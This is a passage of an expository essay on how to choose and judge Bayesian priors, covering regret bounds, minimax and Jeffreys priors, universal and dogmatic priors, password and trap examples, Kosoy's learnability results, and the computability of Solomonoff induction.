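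A tight enough limit on Q's running time would exclude the interpreter with a clock more directly. Kosoy's later conjecture about bounded priors assumes some time-bounded form of sophistication, which she leaves undefined.

### Nobody can compute the cores

Sophistication is also uncomputable. Vitányi's proof starts by assuming that a program could compute it. Given n, the program could then search for the first string whose sophistication exceeds n − 2 log n. If n is one million, that threshold is about 999,960 bits. The search needs only n and a fixed piece of code, so the string it finds has a very short description. But a string's sophistication is never more than its Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, so this string can have no description much shorter than 999,960 bits. This contradiction shows that no such program exists.

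Approximation does not help much. Any compression program gives an upper estimate of K(x), but estimating sophistication is harder. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) points out that it means solving two linked problems, choosing a model and choosing the best way to specify the string given that model. Vitányi cites a stronger result, that even an algorithm given both x and K(x) cannot always get within n/(10 log n) of the sophistication, where n is the length of x. For a million-bit string, that is an error of about 5,000. The abstract of *m-sophistication* states that no procedure that approaches its answer steadily from above or from below can approximate coarse sophistication, even with a very large error.

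Uncomputability is a smaller problem for Kosoy's proposal than instability. The learner predicts from the mixture and never has to find a core, because the grouping is used only to analyse its performance. The bounds for different groupings also hold at the same time. In the template example, the learner is within 1,020 bits of a predictor that knows P and b, and within 20 bits of one that knows only P. Anyone who can write down P can prove the second bound from dominance, without using sophistication. A fixed grouping is needed only to calculate a single figure for the whole prior, such as its Bayesian regret, and changing the allowance c can change that figure.

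## Why judge priors by regret bounds, and how far does that settle the choice?

Even with the list of hypotheses settled, scoring priors by regret needs a justification. The obvious alternative, asking which prior makes the best learner, gives no single answer because every Bayesian learner is the best by its own prior. Suppose one learner gives the heads-heavy coin A a weight of 0.9 and coin B a weight of 0.1, while a second learner reverses the weights. By the first learner's probabilities, its own expected loss on the first toss is 0.95 bits and the second learner's is 1.16 bits. By the second learner's probabilities, the two losses are swapped.

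The same thing happens to agents that act. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it plans with the same prior. This is a weak guarantee, because Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some universal prior puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They also prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum when it plans with one universal prior and is scored with another.

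Regret against each hypothesis separately takes the learner's own prior out of the scoring.

| Prior weights on A and B | Expected regret on the first toss if A is true (bits) | Expected regret if B is true (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.266 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.266 | 0.003 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

People with different priors will calculate the same table, but they may disagree about which column matters more, so a ranking needs a rule for combining the columns. Averaging them with prior weights requires choosing a prior again. Comparing rows by their larger number favours the even prior.

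### Regret or Bayes-optimality?

Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, argued about this in a 2018 forum discussion. Kosoy thought it would be a mistake to give up regret bounds and ask only that an algorithm approach Bayes-optimality, which means doing as well on average over the prior as any policy could. She had the impression, but no proof, that algorithms with limited computing time can approach Bayes-optimality only for some of the classes of environments that are learnable anyway, such as certain classes without traps.

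Her other reason was that a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent animals outcompete animals that run on instinct, and how evolution produced general intelligence in a rather restricted environment. Both are easier to explain if intelligence works in all or most environments. An agent that does well only on average over a huge range of possible worlds might do badly in the actual one.

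Taylor questioned this, arguing that if a simple algorithm, something like AIXI, does well in our world when given some simple prior, then evolution could produce an animal that runs it. Kosoy replied that a theory that leaves an agent's success in our world as a coincidence has missed part of what intelligence is. She also pointed to what she calls Bayesian paranoia, in which an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell never lifts the arm, and so never learns otherwise. Taylor answered that the success would not be a coincidence, because evolution selects the prior from many simple ones.

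The exchange ended with a narrower version of Kosoy's point. Evolution can explain why an animal has a good prior, but not why any simple prior does well in our universe. If the laws of physics are simple enough, an agent with unlimited computing power could know them from the start. There is no comparable argument for agents with limited computing power.

Taylor's reply does not show that Bayes-optimality can be used to choose a prior. Evolution judged priors by how their owners fared in the actual world, which is also an outside standard. Someone picking a prior in advance cannot run that test, but can use regret across many possible worlds as a substitute. Taylor proposed using a fixed prior with no guarantee over a broad class of environments. She thought the right prior would be hard to specify directly and that learning theory might help people find it, though she did not expect the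 theory to produce an algorithm she would trust with big decisions.

The two standards are also closer than the argument makes them seem. A comment under the forum post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, apparently by Kosoy, claims that the Bayesian regret of any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must vanish in the limit relative to some natural prior. Without the word "natural", even an algorithm that does nothing would meet this condition, because some prior puts all its weight on worlds where doing nothing is best.

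### The smallest worst case

Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, set out two standard ways to choose a predictor. One minimises Bayesian regret, which leads back to the prior's own mixture. The other, the minimax criterion, minimises the largest expected regret over all the hypotheses. The minimax criterion needs no prior to begin with, but it ends up selecting one:

smallest achievable worst-case regret = largest mutual information that any prior gives between hypothesis and data

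This is the redundancy–capacity theorem. Coding theorists call expected regret "redundancy" because it is the extra length of a compressed file. Capacity is the most information that a noisy channel can carry. Here the hypothesis is the message and the observations are the noisy signal. Feder and colleagues attribute the 1979 result to Robert Gallager.

Half of the proof follows from the earlier identity between Bayesian regret and mutual information. A predictor's worst-case regret is at least its average regret under any prior. That average is at least the average regret of that prior's mixture, which equals the mutual information. So no predictor can have a worst-case regret below the largest mutual information over all priors.

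For the other half, take the prior that maximises mutual information. If some hypothesis had a regret above the average under that prior, moving a little weight to it would raise the mutual information above its maximum, which is impossible. So no hypothesis has a regret above the average, and the worst case equals the average.

With the two coins, equal weights maximise the mutual information by symmetry, so over three tosses no predictor can guarantee an expected regret below the 0.22 bits found earlier.

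The minimax prior is therefore the one under which we expect to learn the most from the data. It does not describe anyone's beliefs about the world, and it can change with the number of observations. But unlike a prior that spreads weight evenly over a continuous quantity, it leads to the same predictions however that quantity is expressed. Describing a coin by the square root of its bias does not change the mutual information, so it does not change the minimax predictor either.

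Feder and colleagues recommend the criterion only when the resulting bound is small. For very large classes, such as the computable sequences, the guarantee is vacuous. They also doubt that average regret is a good criterion, because it lumps easy-to-learn hypotheses together with hard ones.

### A thousand coin flips

Suppose now that a coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and that we score each prior by its regret on the sequence that actually comes up. The reference predictor uses the bias that best fits that sequence. This is a stricter test than expected regret, because the reference bias is chosen after the whole sequence is known.

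The uniform prior gives every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 the same probability, 1/1,001. If all the tosses are heads, the best-fitting coin always lands heads and gives the sequence a probability of 1, so the regret is log₂ 1,001, or 10.0 bits. If the tosses split evenly, the best-fitting coin is fair and gives exactly 500 heads a probability of about 2.5 per cent. That is about 25 times the probability under the uniform prior, so the regret is about 4.7 bits.

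The Jeffreys prior, with density proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After k heads in n tosses, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of (k + ½)/(n + 1), whereas the uniform prior gives (k + 1)/(n + 2). After ten heads in a row, these probabilities are 95.5 per cent and 91.7 per cent.

The last row of the table is for a prior like the one in the raven example, with half its weight on "always heads" and the rest spread evenly.

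| Prior | 500 heads | 900 heads | 990 heads | 1,000 heads | Worst sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.7 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Jeffreys | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Half "always heads", half uniform | 5.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

No prior has the lowest regret on every sequence. The uniform prior does better than the Jeffreys prior whenever the number of heads is between about 115 and 885. The third prior does far better than the others when every toss is heads, but it needs one extra bit on every other sequence. In the worst case, the Jeffreys prior is better by more than four bits.

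No other predictor could do much better than Jeffreys in the worst case. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences has a best-fitting coin, and the probabilities these coins give to their sequences add up to about 40. Any predictor's probabilities for the sequences add up to 1, so on at least one sequence the best-fitting coin's probability is at least 40 times the predictor's. The predictor's regret on that sequence is at least about 5.3 bits, which is half a bit below the worst case for Jeffreys.

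Someone who expects ordinary coins could still sensibly choose the uniform prior and save 0.65 bits on an even split. Preferring the smallest worst case means accepting extra bits on some sequences to limit the loss on the worst one, and the table shows how many extra bits.

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give every single bias a weight of zero, so the bound log(1/w) is infinite for all of them, even though the actual regret is a few bits. Feder and colleagues fill this gap by counting the weight of all the hypotheses near the truth:

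expected regret over n steps ≤ nε² + log(1/W)

W is the total prior weight of the hypotheses whose expected regret relative to the true one is at most ε² bits per step. For a fair coin and the uniform prior, the biases between 0.484 and 0.516 have a total weight of about 3.2 per cent, so log(1/W) is about 5.0 bits. Predicting with any of these biases instead of the true one adds at most 0.7 bits of expected regret over 1,000 tosses. The bound is therefore 5.7 bits, and the actual expected regret is about 3.9.

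This version also depends less on how the hypotheses are listed. If the same distribution appears twice with weight 1/2 each, both copies are near the truth, so W is 1 and the bound is zero. If all the weight is on C, the average of coins A and B, the old bound gives no guarantee against A. The new bound is one bit, because predicting with C loses at most one bit more than predicting with A.

### What the constant hides

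None of this carries over easily to universal priors, because the usual theorems about them hold only up to a constant. Any two Solomonoff mixtures contain each other as hypotheses, so each dominates the other. If one machine needs 1,000 extra bits to imitate another, the total loss of its mixture exceeds the other's by at most about 1,000 bits on any sequence. The difference in average loss per observation therefore goes to zero as observations accumulate, so a bound that describes only long-run behaviour can't distinguish between these priors.

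This is more reassuring when the machines are fixed before the data. Sterkenburg points out that if someone fixes two machines and then lets the sequence grow, the complexities per symbol converge, but if someone fixes the sequence first and then chooses the machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large. People who have to choose a prior for a particular problem are in the second position. A constant of 1,000 bits allows a learner to do no better than coin-tossing for the first 1,000 steps of a perfectly regular sequence, which is almost three years of daily forecasts.

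A universal prior can also have a prejudice built into it. For example, a prior could put 99.9 per cent of its weight on the hypothesis that the weather will repeat last year's record exactly, and spread the remaining 0.1 per cent as Solomonoff's prior does. It is still universal because every hypothesis has positive weight. The prejudice does a predictor little harm. The first day that differs from last year's record refutes the favoured hypothesis, adding about ten bits of loss, and after that the predictions are the same as Solomonoff's.

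Leike and Hutter describe one attempt to settle the choice by finding a natural universal machine. In 2010 Markus Müller imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and looked for a stationary distribution that would give each machine's long-run share. He proved that none exists. Another suggestion is to accept only machines with short translation programs to and from some reference machine, but then the reference machine has to be chosen.

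### Universal priors that predict well and act badly

An agent can have a prejudice that it never tests. Leike and Hutter build a "dogmatic prior" around any computable policy, such as always pulling the left of two levers. They add a heavily weighted hypothesis to an ordinary universal mixture. The hypothesis makes the same predictions as the mixture while the agent follows the policy, but predicts zero reward forever after the first departure.

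While the agent pulls the left lever, the two parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no observation can shift weight between them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the punishing hypothesis has weight 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, pulling the right lever has an expected value below 0.01. If the left lever gives a reward of 0.2, the agent keeps pulling it forever, even if the right lever would give 0.9.

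Epistemic regret cannot detect the problem, because along the agent's actual history the dogmatic mixture gives the observations slightly more than half the probability that the ordinary mixture gives them. The extra log loss is therefore less than one bit in total, however long the agent stays at the wrong lever. Requiring short translation programs would not exclude the dogmatic prior either. Leike and Hutter's figures imply that if the agent keeps to the policy whenever its expected reward is above 1/1,000, translating in one direction takes about ten bits. Translating in the other direction takes little more than a description of the policy.

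Their other construction, the "indifference prior", is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The machine behind it uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions. Because those bits are random, nothing the agent does affects what it expects to see, so every policy is optimal. The short-translation test does exclude this machine if m is large, because the translation takes m bits. Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural and hope such examples will guide the search for a natural one.

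An agent that plans ahead can do badly even in a prediction game. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and its dogmatic prior makes it expect low later rewards if it deviates from a policy that gets only every third bit right. It then follows that policy and averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing averages 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because the prospect of losing later rewards does not deter it.

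Leike and Hutter blame a lack of exploration, which leaves the biases of the prior in place. Orseau had already proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal, and extended the result to any fixed prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum no matter which universal machine defines the prior. But it must take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

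Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts on it for a while, also avoids depending on the prior in the long run. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that its decision regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes. This guarantee fails when there are traps, which are mistakes the agent can't recover from. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of two worlds where one first move leads to permanent heaven and the other to permanent hell. The moves are swapped between the worlds, so no policy has low regret in both.

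### Objections to universality

Many Bayesians would say that the search for a universal prior was a mistake from the start. Sterkenburg describes the established view as holding that rationality requires coherent beliefs and updating by Bayes' rule, but not any particular prior. A prior expresses assumptions about the world, and any assumptions strong enough to allow learning will fail in some circumstances. Solomonoff's prior looks like an exception only if nature is computable.

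The regret bound suggests a reply that does not depend on what nature is like. We can treat the hypotheses as forecasters without asking which of them is true. Whatever produced the data, the mixture's total loss is at most log(1/w) more than each forecaster's, where w is that forecaster's prior weight. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, in which Reichenbach argued only that induction would succeed if any method could. If people can use only computable methods, a mixture of all computable forecasters appears to provide that guarantee.

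Sterkenburg answers that the mixture is not computable, by Putnam's argument, so it is not one of the methods people can use. He argues that Levin's framework does not solve this problem. The framework enlarges the class to all hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and this class contains its own universal mixture. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities. As the approximations to both improve, the ratio can move up or down, and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate the predictions from below. He concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

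That conclusion seems right for methods meant to compete with every program, but it doesn't affect narrower regret bounds. A computer can run a mixture of finitely many time-limited programs, and the bound against each of them still holds. This mixture isn't universal, though, so someone has to decide which programs are worth matching.

Sterkenburg also objects to using Solomonoff's theory to support Occam's razor. The predictor is reliable because of dominance, and any positive weights provide dominance, whether or not they favour simple hypotheses. A defender can reply that the Solomonoff weights give the best bound up to a constant. This reply is weak because the constant is large enough to accommodate any preference a person might have about a particular hypothesis.

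A forum commenter has a different complaint, that the classical bound persuades people too much and leaves them believing that the problem of finding a reasonable prior is solved. The commenter admits to having once been impressed by the limit on "epistemic errors". Whether the complaint is right depends on how the errors matter. The limit does keep the average harm small for decisions like the one about the umbrella, but the dogmatic prior supports the complaint for an agent that chooses its own observations.

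Even in pure prediction, an agent can do badly under a different scoring rule. In the mailing-list discussion *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Ebtekar (2022) asked whether a universal agent could match every computable agent on every sequence, without assuming that any hypothesis is true. Lattimore replied that no deterministic agent can do so if it must predict each bit as 0 or 1 and is penalized for each mistake. For any such agent, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of its prediction. Over 1,000 rounds of that sequence, the agent makes 1,000 mistakes, while the better of "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most 500.

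Under log loss, the same sequence does almost no damage. Solomonoff's mixture gives each actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least one bit per step. But one of its hypotheses is a program that prints the sequence so far, and this program is only a constant number of bits longer than the sequence. The total loss is therefore within a constant of the loss from coin-tossing. Ebtekar concludes that the mixture's probabilities converge to 50–50 on such a sequence. The agent still has to predict one bit or the other, and it loses as much from a tiny leaning the wrong way as from complete confidence.

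Participants in an earlier forum debate called a similar game unfair because it defeats every deterministic method and turns tiny errors into full losses. One of them answered that real life can be unfair too. Solomonoff's mixture has a further defence, because the hostile sequence against it is uncomputable and so no computable process would produce it. This defence fails for a learner that runs on a computer, since Putnam's construction gives a computable hostile sequence, which an opponent with a copy of the learner's program could generate.

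In the mailing-list discussion, Hutter advised randomising the predictions. With methods from the theory of prediction with expert advice, the learner's regret then grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. If the opponent cannot foresee the learner's random choices, the standard bound for 1,000 rounds is that the learner makes, in expectation, at most about 19 more mistakes than the better of the two constant strategies.

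## Which priors can be learned from a realistic amount of experience?

The usual measure of learning for agents that act is decision regret, the reward an agent loses by not knowing the true environment from the start. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* counts a class of environments as learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per step falls towards zero. For example, an agent might lose a total of 1,000 units of reward in its first 10,000 steps and 10,000 units in its first million, so that its average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

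Kosoy applies the same idea to priors. She discounts a reward n steps ahead by a factor of γⁿ, for some γ below 1. An agent with γ = 0.999 looks ahead roughly 1,000 steps, and one with γ = 0.9999 roughly 10,000. A prior is learnable if a policy can be chosen for each γ so that the Bayesian regret per step goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Bayesian regret is the average of the regret under each hypothesis, weighted by the prior. Decision regret against a fully informed agent is never negative, so the regret under a hypothesis with weight w is at most 1/w times the Bayesian regret. If the Bayesian regret goes to zero, the regret under every hypothesis does too.

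A prior can be learnable however long the learning takes, but statistical feasibility also requires regret to fall at a useful rate. Suppose an agent chooses among K levers, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward. No algorithm can guarantee a total regret much below √(KT) after T steps. With ten levers, and ignoring a constant factor, this bound is 10 per cent of the maximum total reward after 1,000 steps and 1 per cent after 100,000. With a million levers, the average regret per step stays high until the agent has taken many millions of steps.

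### The password game

Kosoy refers to a "password game" when she discusses information that a learner can only find by search. The rules given here are a reconstruction. An agent sits at a prompt that accepts one 20-bit password. At each step it enters a guess and sees whether it works. It earns a reward of 1 per step once it gets in and nothing before then. The prior gives the 1,048,576 possible passwords equal weight, so the agent can only try them one at a time. This takes about 524,000 guesses on average, whereas an agent that knows the password gets in on the first step.

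Before each guess, the agent also predicts whether the guess will work. Its total log loss is exactly 20 bits, whichever guess succeeds. Suppose the first half of the list fails and the next guess works. The prior probability that the first half would fail was 1/2, so the 524,288 failures add one bit of loss in total. The success then had a probability of 1 in 524,288, or 2⁻¹⁹, so it adds 19 bits. If the agent finds the password earlier, the failures contribute less loss and the success contributes more by the same amount. A predictor that knows the password has zero log loss, so all 20 bits are epistemic regret.

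| Steps taken | Expected epistemic regret so far (bits) | Expected share of the informed agent's reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 99.95% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.3 | 52% |
| 10,000,000 | 20 | 5.2% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20 | 0.05% |

After 100,000 steps the agent has predicted almost perfectly but missed 95 per cent of the available reward. The share lost eventually goes to zero, so the game is learnable. But each extra bit in the password doubles the search time while adding only one bit of epistemic regret. With a 100-bit password, the epistemic regret is 100 bits, and an agent that makes a billion guesses per second needs about 20 trillion years on average to find it.

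Low epistemic regret was enough for the umbrella decisions described earlier because a person sees the weather whether or not they carry an umbrella. At the prompt, the agent sees only the result of its own guess, and the first guess yields about 0.00002 bits on average. Epistemic regret depends on how many bits the agent has to learn, while decision regret also depends on how fast its actions can reveal them.

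### Charging for arbitrary information

Suppose the prompt has a light beside each of the 20 digits that shows whether that digit is right. The first guess now reveals the whole password, so the agent gets in by the second step. The prior is the same and the epistemic regret is still 20 bits, but the decision regret falls from about 524,000 steps to one.

A bound that counts only the bits in an environment's description must therefore hold even if all of them belong to a password. For a description of 1,000 bits, it could guarantee nothing useful before about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Yet 980 of those bits might describe physical laws that show up in every observation, with only 20 bits for a password. A fair bound would treat the two kinds of information separately. It would allow about a million steps for finding the password, plus a number of steps for learning the laws that grows moderately with their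 length. That moderate growth needs its own proof, since an agent isn't guaranteed to encounter evidence for a regularity.

Kosoy's grouping of hypotheses avoids this penalty because the reference agent isn't given the password. Reporting how much reward the reference agent loses while searching for the password would make such a bound more informative.

In a note on measuring the intelligence of policies, Kosoy combines a program's length with the logarithm of its running time, so a brute-force search over n bits counts about the same as n extra bits of program. This measure makes sense for comparing a program that stores a string with one that searches for it. It would be wrong for an agent that loses reward with every guess, because the logarithm turns a million lost steps into 20 bits.

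### Traps

More time always helps an agent find a password, but it doesn't help once the agent has fallen into a trap. In the heaven and hell example, moving left first leads to permanent heaven in one world and permanent hell in the other, and moving right does the reverse. Suppose the reward is 1 per step in heaven and 0 in hell, and the prior gives the two worlds equal weight. An agent that moves left with probability p has an expected regret of 1 − p per step in the world where left leads to heaven, and p in the other. The average over the two worlds is 1/2 for any policy and any lifetime, so the prior is unlearnable.

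The problem remains with unequal weights. If the worlds have weights 0.99 and 0.01, the best policy has a constant Bayesian regret of 0.01 per step. The agent still predicts very well. With equal weights, its epistemic regret is at most one bit, because it learns which world it is in from the first reward. By then, however, it can't change the outcome.

A universal prior over all computable environments contains both worlds, since short programs describe them. It is therefore also unlearnable, and its Bayesian regret can never fall below the smaller of the two worlds' weights. As with prediction, whether a prior is learnable depends on how it is split into hypotheses. If the two worlds count as a single hypothesis in which a hidden coin decides where each move leads, even the reference agent earns only 1/2 per step on average. The two-world prior then becomes learnable, although the agent's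 expected reward is unchanged.

Some priors with traps are learnable without any regrouping. Suppose the agent can use one step to read a sign that tells it which move leads to heaven. It then loses only that step's reward. Kosoy thinks humans often investigate safely in this way before they do anything irreversible. However, she says that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every prior.

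An agent that can't achieve vanishing regret could aim for Bayes-optimality instead, but Kosoy reports that this is NP-hard as well, even for deterministic environments. Approximating it is also NP-hard, at least when the error must be below a constant divided by the number of hypotheses.

As a tractable alternative, Kosoy suggests an "expanding safety envelope". Each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions for every state, and the agent takes only actions that appear on every list. As observations rule out hypotheses, fewer lists remain and more actions become available. In the example with the sign, both lists include reading it, and reading it eliminates one of the worlds. Without the sign, the agent has no permitted action. Kosoy argues that a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether the agent will get stuck, but she leaves open what regret bounds such an agent could achieve.

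This approach would replace learning theory's familiar rule of being optimistic under uncertainty, which relies on the learner correcting its mistakes after disappointing results. The rule fails when a disappointing result is permanent. Kosoy proposes being optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic when resolving it would involve a large loss.

In notes on a theory of agents that she now calls formal computational realism, Kosoy accepts that an agent can't in general learn hypotheses about the physical universe, because of traps. Her agent instead learns about computable mathematics by running computations and observing the results. With enough computing power, it can do this in the limit, as long as the computations' side effects can be ignored. This knowledge helps it plan under its prior about the physical universe. Such a regret bound covers only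 the mathematical hypotheses, so it gives no reason to prefer one physical prior to another.

### Bounds for worlds without traps

Thompson sampling's guarantee of sublinear regret assumes a recoverable environment. The definition compares an agent that follows the optimal policy from the start with one that follows the worst policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal one. An environment is recoverable if the difference in value between the two agents' remaining futures goes to zero as t grows.

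Whether an environment is recoverable depends on how far ahead the agent plans. According to *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, a world with finitely many states in which the agent can always return to the good ones is recoverable if the planning horizon keeps growing. With a fixed discount factor, the horizon stays constant, so recovery would have to become faster and faster. The paper gives an example discount function whose horizon grows like the square root of elapsed time. The horizon must grow more slowly than time, or the agent could keep exploring for a constant share of its life.

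The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the password game shows that no single rate could cover all recoverable environments. The game is perfectly recoverable because an agent that knows the password can enter it at any time. But for any number of steps T, a long enough password has more than 10T possible values. Whatever the agent's policy, there is then at least one password that it has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding within T steps. If that password is the correct one, the agent loses, in expectation, more than 90 per cent of the reward available in those steps. Recoverability therefore ensures that an agent can learn eventually, but not that it can do so from a realistic amount of experience.

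A guarantee of sublinear regret can even be the wrong goal for an agent with limited time. The same paper describes a set of levers in which one always gives slightly less than the maximum reward, one of the others gives the maximum, and the rest give nothing. Suppose the maximum is 1, the safe lever gives 0.99, and there are 1,048,576 others. Over 1,048,576 steps, an agent that stays with the safe lever loses about 10,500 units of reward. Thompson sampling never tries the safe lever, because it is not the best one under any hypothesis, and loses about 524,000 units while it searches. It gains more total reward than the agent that stays with the safe lever only if it continues for more than about 52 million steps.

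Kosoy has proved bounds that depend on finer properties of the prior. One covers deterministic worlds with finitely many states, no traps and no hidden information. It depends on the prior's entropy and on what she calls its prediction dimension. This dimension is the length of the longest series of observations in which, before each observation, two hypotheses fit everything so far but disagree about what comes next.

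The silent password prompt has a prediction dimension of 1,048,575, because guesses can keep failing until only one candidate is left. The prompt with lights has a dimension of 1, because one guess is enough to identify the password. The prediction dimension therefore distinguishes the two priors, although both have an entropy of 20 bits.

The dimension can also be small in a world with a huge number of states. Kosoy considers grids in which every cell follows the same rule, and its next state depends on its neighbours and the agent's action. Suppose a cell can be on or off, its next state depends on three cells, and the agent has four actions. Those three cells can form 2³ = 8 patterns. Kosoy's formula multiplies this by the number of actions, plus one to allow for learning the rewards, so the dimension is at most 8 × (4 + 1) = 40. A grid of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ states, but its size doesn't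 affect this limit. She notes that letting the agent see the whole grid is unrealistic.

This bound on regret per step shrinks like √(1−γ) if the world resets periodically, and like the cube root of 1−γ if it doesn't. An agent that looks 1,000 times further ahead therefore has a bound about 32 times lower with resets but only ten times lower without them. Neither version applies directly to the Solomonoff prior, which has infinite entropy. Using either would first require restricting the prior, for example by dropping all programs above a certain length.

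Kosoy then derived a bound for worlds that involve chance, using a technique developed by Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy. It improves the rate without resets to nearly √(1−γ). As γ approaches 1, for some fixed constant C,

regret per step ≤ C·τ·D₁·√( D₂·(D₃ + 1)·(1−γ)·ln(1/(1−γ)) )

The factor τ is the largest difference in total future reward between starting in a good state and a bad one. D₁ measures how many independent ways the probabilities of the next state can vary at a single state and action. D₂ has much the same role as the prediction dimension. D₃ measures how quickly the number of distinguishable hypotheses grows as measurements become more precise, and is zero for a finite list of hypotheses. The bound applies only to worlds where no action can reduce the long-run average reward.

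The prior's weights do not appear in this formula. Two priors that give weight to the same hypotheses get the same bound, even if only one strongly favours simple hypotheses. The result can therefore help someone choose which hypotheses a prior should cover, but not how to weight them. Kosoy has also called bounds of this type unsatisfactory because the worst possible mistake determines the whole guarantee, even if the agent could easily avoid it.

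### From predictions to decisions

Passwords and traps are difficult because an agent's actions determine what it sees and what it can do later. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting without these difficulties. In each of T rounds, an agent picks an action while an opponent picks a state, and the agent then sees the state whatever it did. The agent knows how much reward each action earns in each state. In the password game, this would mean that the prompt displayed the correct password after the first guess. The reference agent is also weaker than an informed agent, because it must play the same action in every round, though it can choose the best one in hindsight.

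If a prediction model has learned the true distribution of states perfectly, the agent can choose the action with the highest expected reward under the model's predictions. Mohri and colleagues show that the agent's expected regret is then at most zero. But for any model, some reward function and hostile sequence of states make the same strategy lose a constant amount per round. The strategy is deterministic, so it has the weakness against a hostile opponent that Lattimore pointed out.

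Adding randomness solves this for a suitable model. The agent plays each action with probability proportional to exp(U/η), where U is the action's expected reward and η is 1/√T for T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds η is 0.01, so between two actions the agent chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time if its expected reward is higher by 0.01, and 99 per cent of the time if it is higher by 0.05. The model predicts each state with probability proportional to one plus the number of times it has appeared. With two possible states, a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives the same rule. The average regret is then at most of order (log T + log A)/√T against any opponent, where A is the number of actions.

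Other models can fail even with this randomness. A model that always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 still does so when the sequence is all ones. Mohri and colleagues show how to repair any model. The agent follows the original model until its regret exceeds the counting model's by more than a set margin, then switches permanently to the counting model. When the states come from the original model, the agent almost never switches. The repaired model's probability for any event differs from the original's by at most A·T^(−α), where the designer chooses α. For two actions (A = 2), a million rounds (T = 10^6) and α = 1, the difference is at most two in a million.

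The paper's abstract describes the two models as exponentially close, but this bound shrinks only as a power of T. The printed regret bound also contains a term that grows with T, apparently because a division by √T is missing. The algorithm's margin includes that division and is about 0.015 per round by the end of the same example.

Two models can thus be almost impossible to tell apart on typical data and still differ greatly in their worst-case decision regret. According to the paper, when the difference on typical data is that small, no training procedure can efficiently distinguish their samples. Training a model only to predict typical data therefore provides no training signal for acquiring the safeguard.

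The repair also requires enough memory. Mohri and colleagues prove that for some models that use only the last T/2 states, every replacement with the same memory either differs from the original by more than 1/24 in the probability of some event or has an average regret above 1/24 on some sequence. This is because two processes can look identical in every window of that length and still almost never have the same next state. If the repaired model can use Δ additional states, its regret falls roughly as 1/√Δ.

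The researchers also trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits. In the original data, ones had a probability of 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. A transformer trained on this data plus selected sequences from the counting model still beat the best fixed action by about 0.16 per step on the original distribution. Its regret also became negligible on the seven other distributions they tested.

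The trained networks were not nearly as close as the theorem allows. Measured over whole sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1, the repaired network was about 0.76 and 0.69 away from two copies of the original. The two copies, which differed only in their random starting values, were 0.42 apart. The researchers explain that small differences in each prediction add up over a long sequence. On single predictions, the average distance was between 0.02 and 0.03 from the repaired network to the copies, and 0.016 between the copies.

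## Why is prediction from a simplicity prior computationally hard?

A learner may have enough data to predict well but still be unable to compute the prediction. The regret bound of log(1/w) bits applies to a learner that predicts from the exact mixture, but it doesn't limit how long that computation takes, and for the Solomonoff prior no finite computation is enough.

### Approximation without a deadline

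A program can still approximate the Solomonoff prior. To estimate the probability of a string x, it runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits finishes printing x. The total rises towards the true value. The estimate of a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as it converges.

Logicians call a quantity limit computable if some program's successive estimates converge to it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares such a program to an anytime algorithm. The user can stop it at any moment, and its current answer will be close to the right one if it has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. After one day, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 might be 0.7. A short program that takes two days to print the sequence might then lower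 the estimate to 0.2.

Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as a minimum requirement for an ideal, since ordinary computers cannot approximate anything that lacks it. Some versions of the Solomonoff prior fail this requirement. The versions differ in how they treat programs that print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more.

| Version | Programs that stop printing | Are the predictions limit computable? |
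|---|---|---|
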